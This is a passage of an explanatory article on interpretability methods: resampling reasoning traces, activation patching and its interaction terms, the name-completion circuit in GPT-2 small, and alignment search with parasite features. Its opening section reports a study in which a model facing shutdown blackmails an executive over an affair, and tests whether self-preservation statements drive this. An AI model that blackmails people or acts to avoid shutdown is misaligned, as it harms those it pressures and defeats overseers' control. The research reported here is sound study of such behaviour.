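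*Thought Branches* found that this difference can be large. Its main scenario gives a model access to a company's emails, which reveal that an executive is about to shut the model down and is having an affair. The researchers took reasoning that had led to blackmail and inserted sentences that might deter it, such as doubts or ethical concerns. The blackmail rate changed little when the sentences were handwritten, came from other models, or had been written by the same model in other contexts. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model had produced at that point in the reasoning had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated blackmail.

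The handwritten sentences shifted the model's immediate plan 65% of the time, against 67% for the resampled ones, so the model was not simply ignoring them. But a shift can go in any direction. In one case the model had been considering the executive's passcode, and a handwritten "But wait, is this really the right approach?" led it to consider exploiting his affair instead.

The researchers conclude that artificial edits can understate the influence of reasoning. This holds for how much the model's own doubts matter when they occur. But for someone who plans to insert a fixed warning into a model's reasoning, the small effect of the handwritten sentence is the estimate that matters. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of how naturally a sentence fits its context, because the resampled sentences only roughly matched the handwritten ones in meaning and may have been more specific.

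A model may also restate an idea after a researcher removes it. In the invented example, if the model came up with the plan again in half of the continuations, accuracy without the original sentence would be 50% instead of 14%, and the measured effect would fall from 72 points to 36. *Thought Branches* addresses this by resampling until the idea no longer appears anywhere in the rest of the text. In the blackmail scenario, all types of sentence looked about equally important when the researchers replaced a sentence only once. Once they also kept the idea from returning, planning sentences stood out as more important, while statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had almost no effect (a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003). These statements were also the easiest to remove and disappeared after about one to four rounds of resampling.

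This measure uses only continuations in which the idea does not reappear. Whether it reappears depends on what the model wrote after the change, so these continuations may differ from the rest in other ways that affect the answer. The result on self-preservation is also limited because the intervention removes a sentence rather than a motive, and the emails about the shutdown remain in the prompt. The researchers call the result a null finding and do not take it as definitive evidence about whether self-preservation plays a role.

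Influence can also be spread across many sentences, with no single sentence showing it. In the study's experiment on hints, the researchers took reasoning that never mentioned the hint and added increasingly long portions of it after the same question with the hint removed. Across 40 questions, the share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as the portions got longer, instead of jumping at one sentence. Changing one sentence at a time could easily have missed this combined effect.

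## What activation patching estimates, and how components interact

Changing a prompt affects the output through many attention heads and MLP layers. Researchers use activation patching to measure how much of the effect passes through one of them. The result depends on which run of the model receives the patch, because components can amplify each other's effects or substitute for each other.

### Direct and indirect effects

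Mediation analysis separates the routes by which a treatment affects an outcome. In an example from Pearl, a drug causes headaches, some patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin, the mediator.

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) brought this method to language models. In its running example, the prompt is "The nurse said that" and the outcome is the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". The model gave "he" 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When the researchers replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. This change is the total effect. To measure the indirect effect through one neuron or attention head, they left "nurse" in the prompt and set the component to the value it takes for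 "man". To measure the direct effect, they changed the word to "man" and held the component at its value for "nurse".

The direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total effect. This surprised Vig and colleagues because language models are far from linear, and on other tasks the sum can differ greatly from the total effect.

### How GPT-2 small finds the name

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output to find the heads the model uses to complete the Mary and John sentence. They compared each sentence with one that has three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to", where no name occurs twice. They then used a method they call path patching, which replaces a head's output along one route at a time. For example, they replaced it only on the direct route to the logits and left what other heads receive from it unchanged.

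Three heads in layers 9 and 10, called Name Movers, supply most of the answer directly. They attend mainly to "Mary" and copy whichever name they attend to. Four S-Inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 (the S stands for the subject, John) reduce the Name Movers' attention to "John". The S-Inhibition heads depend in turn on nine earlier heads, most of which respond to the repetition of "John". The circuit thus applies the short rule in stages, detecting the repeated name, ignoring it and copying the other one. Two further heads, the Negative Name Movers, lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this makes the model less confident and so reduces its loss when it is wrong.

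To check whether they had missed any Name Movers, the researchers ablated all three known ones at once. The logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had taken over. The researchers picked out the eight heads with the largest direct influence after the ablation and named them Backup Name Movers. Someone who had run only this ablation would have concluded that the Name Movers hardly matter.

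Researchers call this compensation self-repair. Wang and colleagues suspected that it came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, so the model learns to work without them. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They ablated one layer at a time on factual prompts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They expected each ablation to lower the top answer's logit by at least the layer's direct contribution, since it could also disrupt later layers. For most layers and prompts, the logit fell by less. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more after the ablation, while late MLP layers that normally lower the logit lowered it less.

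Both kinds of compensation occur in the names circuit. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), the two Negative Name Movers account for 39% of the self-repair that follows ablating the Name Movers. They attend less to the name once the Name Movers have stopped writing it, so they suppress it less. Backup heads compensate by attending more to the name.

Self-repair is usually incomplete. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it for single heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text and found imperfect repair in many heads in the later layers. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) cite McGrath and colleagues' figure that self-repair offsets 70% of an ablated head's effect. At that rate, a head that adds 1.0 to a logit appears to add only 0.3 when ablated.

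Backups also make it hard to tell whether a circuit is complete. With every other head ablated, the 26 heads keep 87% of the full model's logit difference. But if a model had two mechanisms that could each do the task, a circuit with only one of them would pass the same test. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and checked whether the two still performed alike. The two did perform alike when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole groups such as the Name Movers. But an automated search found sets whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between the two, compared with an original logit difference of 3.56, so the 26 heads are not the whole mechanism.

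### Denoising and noising

Let $a$ be the clean prompt about Mary and John, $a'$ the corrupted prompt with three other names, and $Y$ the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". For a component $M$, $Y(a, M(a'))$ is the logit difference when the model runs on the clean prompt but $M$ is set to the value it takes on the corrupted prompt.

Denoising inserts a clean activation into a run on the corrupted prompt and measures how much of the behaviour returns. Noising inserts a corrupted activation into a run on the clean prompt and measures how much of the behaviour disappears. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it.

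In June 2026, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, worked out what each procedure estimates. Denoising estimates the pure indirect effect (PIE):

$$\mathrm{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a').$$

Noising estimates the natural indirect effect (NIE), which contains an additional term:

$$\mathrm{NIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')) = \mathrm{PIE} + \mathrm{INT},$$

$$\mathrm{INT} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a').$$

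INT is the same kind of interaction as in the film reviews, with the component and the rest of the model in place of "good" and "not". It measures how much the component's effect changes when the rest of the model works on the clean prompt instead of the corrupted one. (The names are not uniform. Pearl's own "natural indirect effect" is the quantity that Vaidyanathan and colleagues call PIE, as is the indirect effect in the nurse example, so it is safer to check a paper's formula than its label.)

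In two invented cases, the logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

| | Both parts needed | Either part enough |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt, $Y(a)$ | 4 | 4 |
| Corrupted prompt with clean component, $Y(a', M(a))$ | 1 | 3.5 |
| Clean prompt with corrupted component, $Y(a, M(a'))$ | 1 | 3.5 |
| Corrupted prompt, $Y(a')$ | 0 | 0 |
| PIE (denoising) | 1 | 3.5 |
| NIE (noising) | 3 | 0.5 |
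| INT | 2 | −3 |

The left column resembles an AND gate. Denoising the component restores only 1 because it can do little unless the rest of the model is also in its clean state. Noising it removes 3 because the behaviour mostly fails without it. Heads that work in sequence can produce this pattern, as when an S-Inhibition head needs a Name Mover to act on its output. The right column resembles an OR gate. Either the component or the rest of the model can nearly produce the behaviour alone, so noising the component removes only 0.5. A head with a backup can produce this pattern.

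The component has no definite share of the behaviour in either case. In the AND case, the component and the rest of the model each have an NIE of 3, so their NIEs add up to 6, while the total effect is 4 and their PIEs add up to 2. In the OR case, the NIEs add up to 1 and the PIEs to 7. The sums match the total effect only if INT is zero, and Vig and colleagues found that it was roughly zero in their data.

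### When denoising and noising agree

INT arises because a patch changes only one component. The residual stream carries everything else around that component to the later layers, which then combine the two. Let $\delta_M$ be the difference between the component's clean and corrupted outputs, and $\delta_B$ the corresponding difference in everything that bypasses it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

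$$\mathrm{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B,$$

where $\bar{H}$ describes how strongly the later computation curves, averaged over the states between the four runs. If the later layers simply add the two contributions, INT is zero however different the prompts are. Otherwise, the bound on its size shrinks as the prompts become more alike.

Experiments fit this account. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of several models by PIE and by NIE and computed the rank correlation, which is 1 when the two rankings are identical. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, the correlation was 0.996. For the Mary and John task, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt only swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it used three unrelated names, and in GPT-2 medium the latter fell to 0.15. The lowest correlation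 was 0.10, in GPT-2 XL on a task about completing a year.

Such low correlations may exaggerate the disagreement about important heads. Most heads contribute little to any one task, so tiny differences can determine their order in either ranking, yet a rank correlation gives them as much weight as the Name Movers.

The result for similar prompts suggests why the effects added up for Vig and colleagues. In one of their datasets the clean and corrupted prompts differed by a single pronoun. This doesn't make similar prompts the better choice in general. When the corrupted prompt only swaps the names, it still contains a repeated name, so patching cannot show which heads detect repetition. Noising then leaves all four of the circuit's Induction heads, which help to detect the repeated name, out of the top 26. With three unrelated names, it ranks one of them second. (What else a replacement value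 does to a model is a separate problem.)

Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on models compiled from short programs, because they know the mechanisms of these models. Such models mostly lack interactions. For 99 of 129 compiled programs in one benchmark, INT was practically zero for every component and pair of inputs. The compiler, Tracr, stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each later step reads only the variables it needs, so the effects usually add. A method that ignores interactions could therefore score well on this benchmark and still misrank the heads of GPT-2.

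### What each ranking misses

The table illustrates the disagreement for the heads of the names circuit. It gives their average effects on the logit difference over 1,000 pairs of prompts, with each head's rank among all 144 in brackets. Head 9.9 is head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero.

| Head | Role | PIE | NIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name Mover | 2.58 (1st) | 0.29 (12th) | −2.28 |
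| 9.6 | Name Mover | 1.09 (2nd) | −0.47 (142nd) | −1.56 |
| 10.10 | Backup Name Mover | 0.48 (4th) | 0.11 (20th) | −0.37 |
| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | −0.02 (133rd) | 1.21 (1st) | 1.24 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.02 (19th) | 1.08 (2nd) | 1.06 |
| 4.11 | Previous Token | 0.00 (62nd) | 0.45 (7th) | 0.45 |

Denoising misses heads whose contribution depends on the rest of the sentence. Head 8.6 normally reduces the Name Movers' attention to "John". The corrupted prompt contains no "John" to ignore and no "Mary" to copy, so restoring this head there has no effect on the logit difference. Eight of the nine earlier heads also fall outside the top 26 by PIE, even though the S-Inhibition heads rely on them to identify the repeated name.

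Noising misses heads that others can replace. Inserting head 9.9's clean output into the corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.58, but corrupting the head in an otherwise clean run lowers it by only 0.29. Head 9.6 even appears harmful, since corrupting it raises the logit difference by 0.47. The four backup heads that most resemble Name Movers rank between 4th and 12th by PIE but between 15th and 128th by NIE.

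Which ranking to use depends on the question. NIE is right for predicting what happens if one head fails and the rest of the model works as usual. PIE is right for finding heads that can push the answer towards "Mary" on their own. Neither is suitable for listing the parts of a mechanism, because the list must include both heads that work only in combination with others and heads that others could replace. Measuring both takes just one more patched run per component, and the difference between them shows for which components a single number would mislead.

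Ranking by effect size also puts the Negative Name Movers last or next to last on both measures, because they lower the logit difference, even though they are part of how the model normally arrives at its answer. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a researcher could seem to recover all of a model's performance with half of the helpful heads by leaving out the harmful ones.

### Patching several components together

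It is tempting to read a negative INT as the sign of a backup, but INT covers a head's interaction with the whole rest of the model and does not identify the other party. To find out whether two particular heads interact, a researcher has to patch them separately and together. Let $Y(\varnothing)$ be the outcome on the clean prompt and $Y(\{A, B\})$ the outcome after noising heads $A$ and $B$. Then

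$$Y(\varnothing) - Y(\{A,B\}) = \mathrm{NIE}(A) + \mathrm{NIE}(B) + \mathrm{xINT}(A,B).$$

The last term, the cross-interaction, is positive if each head matters more once the other is removed, as when one backs up the other, and negative if each matters less. Its sign is therefore the opposite of INT's. If the rest of the model in the invented cases were a single component, the cross-interaction would be −2 in the AND case and +3 in the OR case.

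By this test, some of the Backup Name Movers do not back up the Name Movers. Three of the four that most resemble Name Movers, including head 10.10, had about the same effect whether or not Vaidyanathan and colleagues had also corrupted the Name Movers, so their negative INT must come from some other interaction. Corrupting the Name Movers also revealed changes in other heads that measuring one head at a time would not have revealed. Head 10.2's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31, even though its INT is close to zero (−0.07), and head 11.2 went from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24.

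Large groups of heads also interact. Corrupting the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Corrupting the circuit alone lowered it more in 860 of the 1,000 pairs of prompts. The difference comes from the 118 heads outside the circuit. They help while the circuit is intact, so corrupting them lowers the logit difference by 1.44, but once the circuit is corrupted they push towards the wrong name, and corrupting them too raises it by 1.08. Their contribution of 1.44 therefore holds only while the circuit works, and the drop from corrupting the circuit does not measure what the circuit contributes on its own.

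MLP layers show a milder version of this in the task about years, which uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The outcome is the model's average score for endings later than 32 minus its average score for the others. Ablating one early MLP layer of GPT-2 small lowered this difference by 0.37, and ablating another lowered it by 0.52. Ablating both lowered it by 1.11, more than the sum of the separate effects, 0.89. Each layer partly compensates for the loss of the other, so testing one layer at a time underestimates how much the pair matters.

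With 26 heads, testing every combination is impractical. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads because they had already sorted the heads by function and could remove a whole group. Another approach is to add heads to a set one at a time and test the whole set at each step. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) did this with Pythia-410M. Their prompts contained 50 copies of one symbol and 150 of another, or the reverse, and the effect they measured was how much reversing the counts changed the model's preference between two answer words. At each step, they added the head that most improved the set's combined score on two tests. The first measures how much of the effect disappears when all the chosen heads output zero. The second measures how closely the effect is reproduced when the heads' outputs are replaced with their averages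 from the opposite condition.

A perfect set of heads would score 2 on the two tests combined. For three of the four orders in which the symbols appeared, the step-by-step search chose several heads and scored 1.41, 1.83 and 1.69. Sets of the same size, chosen by ranking heads on their individual patching effects, scored 1.29, 1.70 and 1.52. The search probably did modestly better in part because it took interactions into account. But it also optimized the combined score directly, whereas the ranking used only one direction of one test.

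### Interactions that single patches cannot detect

Researchers describing a circuit usually reuse numbers measured one head at a time. If patching a Name Mover changes the logit difference by 0.5, they assume that the patch would have the same effect after an earlier head is changed. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, November 2026) shows that single patches generally cannot test this assumption.

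Suppose head $A$ feeds head $B$, and a single number summarises each head's output, $s$ for $A$ and $t$ for $B$. Suppose also that $B$ copies $A$, so $t = s$ unless we intervene on $B$, and that both are 1 on the clean prompt. Two rival hypotheses about the outcome are $Y = s + t$ and $Y = s + t + 5(s-1)(t-s)$.

| Run | $s$ | $t$ | First hypothesis | Second hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
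| Patch $A$, let $B$ respond | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch $B$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch $A$, hold $B$ at its clean value | 0 | 1 | 1 | −4 |

The hypotheses give the same result whenever the researcher patches only one head, whatever value she inserts. If she patches $A$, then $B$ follows and $t - s$ is zero. If she patches $B$, then $A$ keeps its clean value and $s - 1$ is zero. She can distinguish the hypotheses only by intervening on both heads. In general, when $B$ responds linearly to $A$, with $t = ms + c$, patching one head at a time cannot detect any multiple of $(s - s_0)(t - ms - c)$, where $s_0$ is $A$'s clean value.

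Kadu and colleagues calculate how much this leaves undetermined if each connection is a straight line and the outcome is a cubic function of the heads' outputs. Such a function is a weighted sum of terms such as $s$, $st$ and $s^2t$, whose powers add up to at most three. With two heads there are ten terms, including the constant. Patching one head at a time gives data along two lines. The cubic has four coefficients on each line, and the lines share the clean state, so the data fix at most $4 + 4 - 1 = 7$ of the ten dimensions and leave at least 30.0% undetermined. With five heads there are 56 terms and the data fix at most 16 dimensions, which leaves at least 71.4% undetermined.

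These percentages count dimensions in a space of hypotheses. They do not describe a real transformer, where a dimension that single patches miss may have no effect. The result also depends on how one head feeds the next. If the connection includes the kind of normalisation that transformers use, single patches can miss only terms of degree five or higher, and if it includes a softmax, as attention does, they cannot completely miss any polynomial term.

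In trained models, single patches gave weak evidence rather than none. Kadu and colleagues analysed 185 runs in GPT-2 small and two Qwen models. Each run used a pair of attention layers and represented each layer's output as a single number. Single patches could in principle distinguish every pair of cubic hypotheses. But in 171 of the runs, the interaction term that the connection predicts was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when the researchers patched both layers than when they patched only one. They chose this analysis after seeing the runs, and the runs share prompts and tasks, so the count of 171 does not predict how often this would happen elsewhere.

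### A direct test on one connection

To find out whether a head's effect carries over, a researcher can run the missing combinations. Let $s_0$ and $t_0$ be the two heads' clean outputs, and $s_1$ and $t_1$ the replacements. The four-point contrast is

$$T_C = Y(s_1, t_1) - Y(s_1, t_0) - Y(s_0, t_1) + Y(s_0, t_0).$$

It is zero if replacing $B$'s output has the same effect before and after the change to $A$. In the invented example, it is 0 under the first hypothesis and 5 under the second. The test requires two runs that single patching does not include, one with both heads replaced and one with $A$ replaced and $B$ held at its clean output. It also works on the heads' full outputs, without summarising them in one number.

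Kadu and colleagues applied it to the S-Inhibition heads and the Name Movers in GPT-2 small. They paired each of the four S-Inhibition heads with each of the three Name Movers on three prompts, kept the 31 of 36 combinations that passed their checks, and tested 256 joint states in each. In the median combination, changing the S-Inhibition head altered the Name Mover's effect by 2.62% of its typical size (a root mean square over the 256 states). The largest change within each combination had a median of 17.4% across combinations, so the change in a single state can be larger than the average.

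They then preregistered two limits, 0.10 logits and 1% of the range over which the Name Mover's effect varied, and repeated the test on 24 new prompts from eight templates. All eight templates stayed within both limits. The second limit is less strict than it sounds because, in the first experiment, this range was about six and a half times the typical effect. The plan also included a comparison with early heads that have no known role in the task, but most of those heads' contrasts were too close to numerical noise for a conclusion. Because the plan required every part to succeed, Kadu and colleagues call the overall result exploratory.

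For these heads, then, the numbers from single patches to the Name Movers can be reused with little error. The researchers could not have learned this from the single patches alone. A cubic function they fitted to the single-patch data predicted the contrasts with a typical error of 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for predicting zero every time.

This small contrast is consistent with the table of heads, where nearly all of the effect of S-Inhibition head 8.6 is interaction, because the two experiments measure different things. S-Inhibition heads work by changing where the Name Movers attend, and therefore what they write. Kadu and colleagues set the Name Mover's output themselves in every run of the contrast, so the S-Inhibition head could not change it. They measured only whether the later computation adds the two heads' outputs, and it nearly does. Vaidyanathan and colleagues let later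 heads respond to each patch, so the interactions they measured include the influence of one head on another.

The link between the two measures is exact. If $t(s_1)$ is the output that $B$ computes by itself after a patch to $A$, the definitions give

$$\mathrm{xINT}(A,B) = -T_C - \big[\,Y(s_1, t_0) - Y(s_1, t(s_1))\,\big].$$

The term in square brackets is the part of $A$'s effect that passes through $B$. Under the first hypothesis in the invented example, where $Y = s + t$ and $B$ copies $A$, this term equals 1. The cross-interaction is therefore −1, even though $T_C$ is zero and the outcome is a plain sum. So a negative cross-interaction between two heads in sequence may mean only that one acts through the other.

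Both papers show that effects measured one component at a time do not determine what happens when several change, and both groups agree that researchers can measure the missing part with a few more runs. The two groups have not yet tested the same quantity on the same connection. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report the S-Inhibition heads' cross-interactions with eleven other heads, but not with the three Name Movers. Kadu and colleagues did not measure how much patching an S-Inhibition head changes what a Name Mover writes.

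## Why a matching mechanism can be found where none exists

Wang, Variengien and colleagues patched one group of heads after another to work out what the Name Movers do. Researchers can instead start by writing down an algorithm that the model might be using, then search its activations for the algorithm's variables. Such a search has many adjustable parameters, and with enough of them it can succeed even on a model that cannot do the task.

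### Matching interventions

Anyone with a network's weights can explain its output as a long series of multiplications and additions, but Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that this gives a human reader no understanding. The theory of causal abstraction defines when a short algorithm faithfully simplifies a network. Roughly, the network implements the algorithm if matching interventions on the two have matching results.

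One candidate algorithm for the names task has a single internal variable, the pattern of names. In the Mary and John sentence, the second name is repeated, so the pattern is ABBA and the algorithm outputs the first name, "Mary". In "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave a drink to", the pattern is ABAB and the algorithm outputs the second name, "Bob". If a researcher runs the algorithm on the Mary sentence but sets the pattern to ABAB, the value from the Alice sentence, the algorithm outputs "John".

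If a model implements this algorithm, some part of its activations plays the role of the pattern. Copying that part from the run on the Alice sentence into the run on the Mary sentence should make the model prefer "John" to "Mary". This is called an interchange intervention, which is activation patching combined with a prediction of its effect. The sentence that receives the patch is the base, and the one that supplies it is the source.

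### How distributed alignment search works

A variable does not have to sit in its own neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that computes the logical AND of two inputs, each 0 or 1:

$$h_1 = x_1 \cos 20^\circ - x_2 \sin 20^\circ, \qquad h_2 = x_1 \sin 20^\circ + x_2 \cos 20^\circ, \qquad o = h_1 + h_2 - 1.8.$$

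The network outputs "true" when $o$ is above zero, which happens only when both inputs are 1. The algorithm under test stores each input in its own variable and then combines them. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping the first variable gives the algorithm two true values, so it outputs "true". Swapping the neuron $h_1$ in the network gives $o = 0.60 + 0.94 - 1.8 = -0.26$, so the network outputs "false".

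The swap fails because each neuron holds a mixture of the two inputs. Rotating the pair $(h_1, h_2)$ back by 20 degrees recovers $x_1$ and $x_2$ as separate coordinates. If the researcher swaps the first coordinate and then undoes the rotation, $o$ is 0.08 and the network outputs "true", as predicted.

In general, an alignment map $\phi$ translates an activation into new coordinates, of which a set $S$ stands for the variable. With $h^b$ for the base activation and $h^s$ for the source activation, the swapped activation is

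$$h^* = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h^s)_S,\; \phi(h^b)_{\text{rest}}\big).$$

The map has to be invertible, since the researcher must be able to translate the result back. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{network's output after swap } i = \text{algorithm's output after swap } i\big].$$

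The AND network has 16 combinations of base and source. Swapping the rotated coordinate gives the right answer in all 16, but swapping the raw neuron $h_1$ still gives it in 15 (94%). The right answer is "false" in 12 of the 16, so a network that always output "false" would score 75%. A high score for one alignment therefore means little until it is compared with the alternatives.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds the rotation automatically:

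1. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer and the number of coordinates for each variable.
2. She draws pairs of base and source inputs and runs the algorithm with the swap, which gives a target answer for each pair.
3. Starting from an arbitrary rotation, a program makes the same swaps in the network and compares its outputs with the targets.
4. The program adjusts the rotation to make the targets more probable, leaving the network's weights alone, and repeats the previous step many times.

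The search's targets come from the algorithm, so it looks for swaps that make the network behave like the algorithm. Ordinary patching of a specified attention head has no adjustable parameters, so it cannot be fitted to the hypothesis in this way.

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a task called hierarchical equality. A network receives two pairs of objects and must answer true if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, and (A, B, C, C) is false. The natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. In the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, DAS found a rotation that matched this algorithm with 100% accuracy, while the best groups of raw neurons found by brute-force search reached 60%. By the third layer, accuracy was at chance, 50%. A rival algorithm that stores the identity of the first object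 stayed close to chance in every layer, so the method can reject a hypothesis even when it uses rotations. These scores were measured on the same swaps used to fit the rotation.

A perfect score can still mislead. Geiger and colleagues also studied BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, after training it to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs in a single word ("taxi" and "car", for example). DAS found coordinates in the ninth layer that behaved exactly like a variable for whether the first word implies the second. But a further search split those coordinates almost perfectly into separate representations of the two words, so they concluded that the model was storing the words there rather than the relation between them. The same test on the equality network did no better than chance, which suggests that this network does store the relation.

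### The any-algorithm theorem

The definition of causal abstraction does not require the alignment map to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, worked out what follows if it may be any invertible function. They proved that a perfect alignment then exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
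- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables, and at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof builds a map that works like a lookup table. No other input produces the activation for the Mary sentence, so $\phi$ can map that activation to any code, such as one coordinate for "ABBA" and others that identify the sentence. After the swap, the code contains "ABAB" and the coordinates that identify the Mary sentence. The inverse map only has to turn this code into an activation that makes the network output "John", and the third assumption guarantees that one exists. The map can therefore contain the right response to every possible swap, whatever the network does with the pattern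 of names.

The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second assumption holds with probability 1 for a transformer with random weights, if it computes with unlimited precision. The third can fail in theory for models with large vocabularies, though they cite evidence that it seems to hold in practice. The theorem covers swaps whose values come from running the network on real inputs, the kind researchers use. It shows that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could find it from a limited number of examples.

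### Perfect scores from random models

To see whether such maps can be found, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network, whose size they could vary. They tested the pattern algorithm on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, including untrained versions with random weights. Accuracy reached 100% on untrained models of every size. The theorem doesn't cover this result, because an untrained model does not solve the task and so violates the fifth assumption. The experiment is separate evidence that a powerful map can supply an algorithm that the model lacks.

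This is possible partly because the score depends only on the logits for the first tokens of the two names in the sentence. The map only has to change which logit is larger, whether or not the model would still produce sensible English.

The algorithm could also be aligned with the two smallest models, which could not do the task even after full training, though the alignment was less accurate than with their random versions. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most powerful map scored close to 100% at every stage, including before training. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's own and came close to 100% only when the model was fully trained.

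On the hierarchical equality task, the most complex maps scored over 80%, against 50% for chance, on networks with random weights. In trained networks, nonlinear maps found the two equality checks in all three layers with almost perfect accuracy. With linear maps, the checks are easy to manipulate in the first layer and hard in the third, so a researcher who used only linear maps might conclude that the network stores the checks early and then discards them.

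Sutter and colleagues also showed the problem in networks whose mechanism they had chosen. The task was to compute "($a$ and $b$) or ($b$ and $c$)", where each letter stands for an equality between two objects. One algorithm stores "$a$ and $b$" and "$b$ and $c$". A rival stores $b$ and "$a$ or $c$", which gives the same output because the two formulas are equivalent. They trained a network to keep the first algorithm's variables in its second layer. Linear maps matched the network to that algorithm perfectly, but to the rival only about 75% of the time. Nonlinear maps matched it to both almost equally well. When they trained a network on the rival's variables instead, they found the same pattern with the two algorithms swapped.

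The linear maps gave the right result both times, which counts in their favour. However, the training had assigned the variables to particular neurons, which made them especially easy for a linear map to find. Variables may be harder to find in networks that develop their own way of storing them.

Nonlinear maps did not always succeed. On hierarchical equality, the rival algorithm that stores the first object stayed near 50% with every map the researchers used. A nonlinear map trained on only 1,000 swaps scored over 99% on those same swaps, but when trained on 1.28 million, it never scored above 55%. The researchers suspect the map was too small for the complicated function the proof describes.

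### Maps that are too weak and maps that prove nothing

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. If researchers allow only linear maps, they assume that models store information linearly and will miss variables stored in other forms. There is evidence of such forms in some models' activations, where days of the week lie on a circle and numbers lie on a helix. But if researchers allow any invertible map, they will find a match whether or not the model uses the variable. Nobody has a principled way to decide which maps to allow between these two extremes.

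Probing faced the same difficulty years earlier, and the dispute over Hewitt and Liang's control tasks did not resolve it. Causal abstraction also faces it if the map is flexible enough, because part of the effect then comes from the map. The method was supposed to avoid the problem by intervening on the model and checking the effect.

Sutter and colleagues advise deciding case by case how much to restrict the map. Researchers with independent reasons to think that a feature is linear can allow only linear maps. Otherwise, they have to balance the map's accuracy against its complexity, and Sutter and colleagues offer no formula for this.

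### Parasite features

A search restricted to linear maps can still find a mechanism that isn't real. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe a thought experiment about an ordinary English language model that matches verbs to their subjects ("the key is", "the keys are"). They imagine adding a neuron that takes the value −1 when the subject is a man and +1 when it is a woman. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so adding it doesn't change the model's output for any input.

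A linear map can nevertheless make this inert neuron appear to control the verb. Suppose the activation consists of two numbers, the gender neuron and a number that determines the verb ("are" if it is above zero, "is" if it is below). "The man" gives (−1, −1) and "the woman" gives (1, −1), since both are singular. When a researcher swaps one coordinate of a linear map, the result is

$$h^* = h^b + \big(r \cdot (h^s - h^b)\big)\, w,$$

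where $r$ is the direction along which the map reads the variable and $w$ the direction along which it writes the new value. An invertible map can have $r = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$. With "the man" as the base and "the woman" as the source, the swap gives

$$(-1, -1) + 2 \times (1, 1) = (1, 1),$$

and the model continues with "are". The opposite swap gives (−1, −3) and "is", while swaps between two men or two women change nothing. The subject's gender seems to control the verb's number, but the connection between them exists only in the map.

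A parasite feature combines a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output. Both directions can be active in ordinary use, whereas the dispute over subspace patching is about dormant pathways.

Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can make such a connection whenever the activations are well enough separated. Let $k$ be how far the swap moves an activation along the steering direction for each unit of difference along the separating direction. Then $k$ must satisfy

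$$\frac{m + t}{2d} < k < \frac{\text{gap}}{\text{spread}}.$$

On the left, $t$ is the distance along the steering direction beyond which the output is settled, $m$ is the furthest any ordinary activation lies along that direction, and each group of inputs lies at least $d$ from the midpoint along the separating direction. If $k$ is above this bound, the push is strong enough to change the output when base and source belong to different groups. On the right, the gap is the smallest distance between an ordinary activation and the threshold $t$, on either side, and the spread is the largest difference within a group. Keeping $k$ below this bound prevents two sentences about women from changing each other's verbs. A suitable $k$ exists if the left side is smaller than the right.

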